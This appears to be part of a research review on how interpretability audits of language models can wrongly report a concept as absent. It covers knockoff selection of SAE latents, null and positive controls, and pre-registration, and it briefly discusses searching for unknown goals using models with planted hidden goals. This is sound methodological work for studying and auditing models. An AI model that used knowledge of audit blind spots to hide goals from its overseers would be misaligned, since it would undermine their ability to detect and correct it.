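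(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the acceptable false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to 512 latents from Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. At a q of 10%, the method selected 129 latents, of which at most about 13 should be false alarms on average. The guarantee requires knowing how the latents' strengths vary together. Enkhbayar approximated this with a normal distribution, which is a rough fit for latents that are zero on most inputs.

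Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal. This doesn't follow, because the method limits false alarms but doesn't measure how many real latents it missed. The test also covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, so it could not have selected a rare one, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. An auditor who used knockoffs to report that a rare concept was absent could have removed the concept's latent before the test.

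### Null controls are not enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) shows why an audit needs controls in both directions. One experiment concerns simplified models of chaotic systems, which are commonly tested on whether they can predict their own future. A model that sets everything to zero does this perfectly and passed on 124 of 129 systems, a mistake that a null control exposes.

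In another experiment, the researchers trained SAEs on two small Pythia models at two layers each. They labelled each latent with the token most over-represented after it fired, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall. The rule correctly rejected all 16 null cases, such as random directions and scrambled latents, but these were easy to reject because none scored above 1.2.

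The researchers then tested the labels of strongly matching latents by removing each latent's contribution from the model's activations. If a label is right, this should make the model worse specifically at predicting the token it names. That happened for 45% of the 405 latents they could test, compared with 0.5% of similar latents with other labels. A rule that rejected every null case had therefore accepted many labels that this second test did not confirm.

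Some of those labels may be right, because the removal test can also miss real effects. As a positive control, the researchers removed a direction that they had calculated would strongly influence the same token.

| Model and layer | Labels confirmed | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
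| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |

In the third row, removing the direction usually damaged other predictions more than the intended one, so the control had failed. The 7% in that row therefore doesn't mean that the test misses 93% of real effects. The researchers rely only on the two Pythia-160M rows, where the controls behaved as intended and the test detected 90% of them overall.

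Even 90% may be too optimistic for real latents. The removal test did not confirm 222 labels, but 100 of them gained support when the researchers instead activated the latents on text where they were normally inactive. An auditor who used only the removal test might have reported that the model does not use any of the 222 latents in the way their labels suggest. Some of the 100 could be false alarms because the activation test had no matched controls, but the disagreement between the tests suggests that the positive controls were easier to detect than many real effects.

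### Registered studies in practice

The October study also shows that a plan can change and still be useful. The researchers fixed their main comparison on 1 September, then revised seven parts of the analysis after seeing the first result. With the revisions, the share of latents confirmed went from 46% to 45% for selected latents and from 7% to 0.5% for controls. They list each change and note that the 45% would be 31% if latents too rare to test counted as unconfirmed. Readers can therefore judge how much the conclusion depends on the later choices.

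In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models that learned rules such as using "she" after a girl's name, and in some cases lost them later in training. Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored.

The researchers treated a prediction as unscoreable if the measurement or the experiment failed a validity check fixed in advance. For example, they edited the training text to destroy the pronoun rule. At one strength of the edit, the rule disappeared in all three runs, as they had predicted, but the edit also damaged unrelated abilities in two of them, so they didn't count the prediction as a success. Under another check, they discarded any run in which their measure of the model's preference for the rule never reached a minimum level, because a low reading at the end of such a run could mean either that the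 model had lost the rule or that the measure had never worked.

An audit needs the same third category, because without it a broken measurement that shows nothing looks exactly like evidence of absence.

Eftekharizadeh set a stricter rule, under which a failed test supports only "not established". In the main experiment, the researcher found a direction that encoded which option the expert had named, edited it, and checked whether the explanation changed. A result counted as evidence only if it met three registered conditions:

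1. The effect was clearly different from zero.
2. A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced less than half of the effect.
3. The scrambled direction's own effect was practically zero, within a tenth of the effect of changing the cue.

None of the three main models passed the scrambled-direction control. In the model with the largest effect, the scrambled direction reproduced 61–76% of that effect. A random direction with similar geometry would not have revealed this problem. A fourth model passed on one measure, but Eftekharizadeh doesn't treat the result as conclusive because the edits to the real and scrambled directions differed in size.

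"Not established" is the right verdict on whether the explanations use the cue at all, since another direction, layer or kind of encoding might carry it. But the data can support a narrower claim of absence, which is useful to report alongside that verdict. Erasing the direction in the smallest of the three models had an effect between −0.003 and 0.003, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. That interval is narrow enough to conclude that this edit has almost no effect on the measured output in that model.

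### Objections to registration

Auditors can use pre-registration even when their work involves exploration, though some researchers may object that nobody can plan an exploration in full, especially a search for an unknown goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes exploratory work from its framework. But an auditor can explore freely on one set of inputs and then register a test for another, as Eftekharizadeh did by revising methods on development data and analysing the test data once. For an unknown goal, the auditor can register the tools, the hours and the stopping rule, and measure the whole procedure's detection rate on models with planted goals.

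A rigid plan could make an audit worse by stopping the auditor from following a promising lead. The plan can avoid this by allowing extra searches that change "absent" to "undecided" or "present", but never the reverse. These searches might add false alarms, but they can't cause the audit to wrongly report a concept as absent.

A registered plan can still use a method that fails to detect what it is meant to measure. Li and Sreedhar registered a method for counting how often the training text supported each rule. On web text, it counted no girls' names because of how the text was divided into tokens. Two predictions that relied on the counts failed, and only a later check revealed the fault. An auditor using this count as a result would have followed the plan exactly and still reported a false absence.

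Registration also doesn't guarantee that anybody carries out the plan. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) studied whether edits to a model's activations work the same way in chats and in longer tasks. Pinto reports that one registered control never ran and that the plan included outcomes that none of the code could have produced. If an audit's code can't return "present", the audit can't detect a concept even when the model has it, and registering the plan doesn't fix this.

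Registration limits what an auditor can change after seeing the results, while positive controls test whether the audit can detect anything. Before registering the plan, an auditor can catch many faults by running the complete code on known cases and confirming that the code can return all three verdicts.

### Disclosing assumptions and sharing guidelines

Two proposals from 2026 would make such weaknesses easier for outsiders to find. Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to do five things:

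- say whether they make a causal claim
- name the strategy that supports it
- list its assumptions
- test each core assumption or say what would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed

Lin and Liu point out that work with SAEs assumes the dictionary captures every feature that matters to the model's behaviour. A report of absence based on a feature search depends on this assumption more than a positive finding does. They also point out that removing a component may have no effect even when the concept is present, if the model represents it in many places.

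Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section devoted to such assumptions. However, the people who checked these papers read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't rule out such a section in the main text. A check of a sample of ten gives better evidence because it included searches of the main text, and it found no such section either. Lin and Liu accept that authors might respond with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers distinguish real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist.

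In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results and gradually turn them into shared guidelines. Their early examples include running every method on null baselines, reporting unfavourable cases, and checking how many instances of a concept a sparse feature misses. They also want a system that tracks the evidence each claim depends on. If someone later showed that a dictionary missed a whole kind of concept, the system could flag every report of absence that relied on that dictionary.

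Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want the guidelines to stay open to revision. Revisions could conflict with registration if an auditor could choose whichever version made the result look best. A plan can prevent that by naming the version in force at registration.
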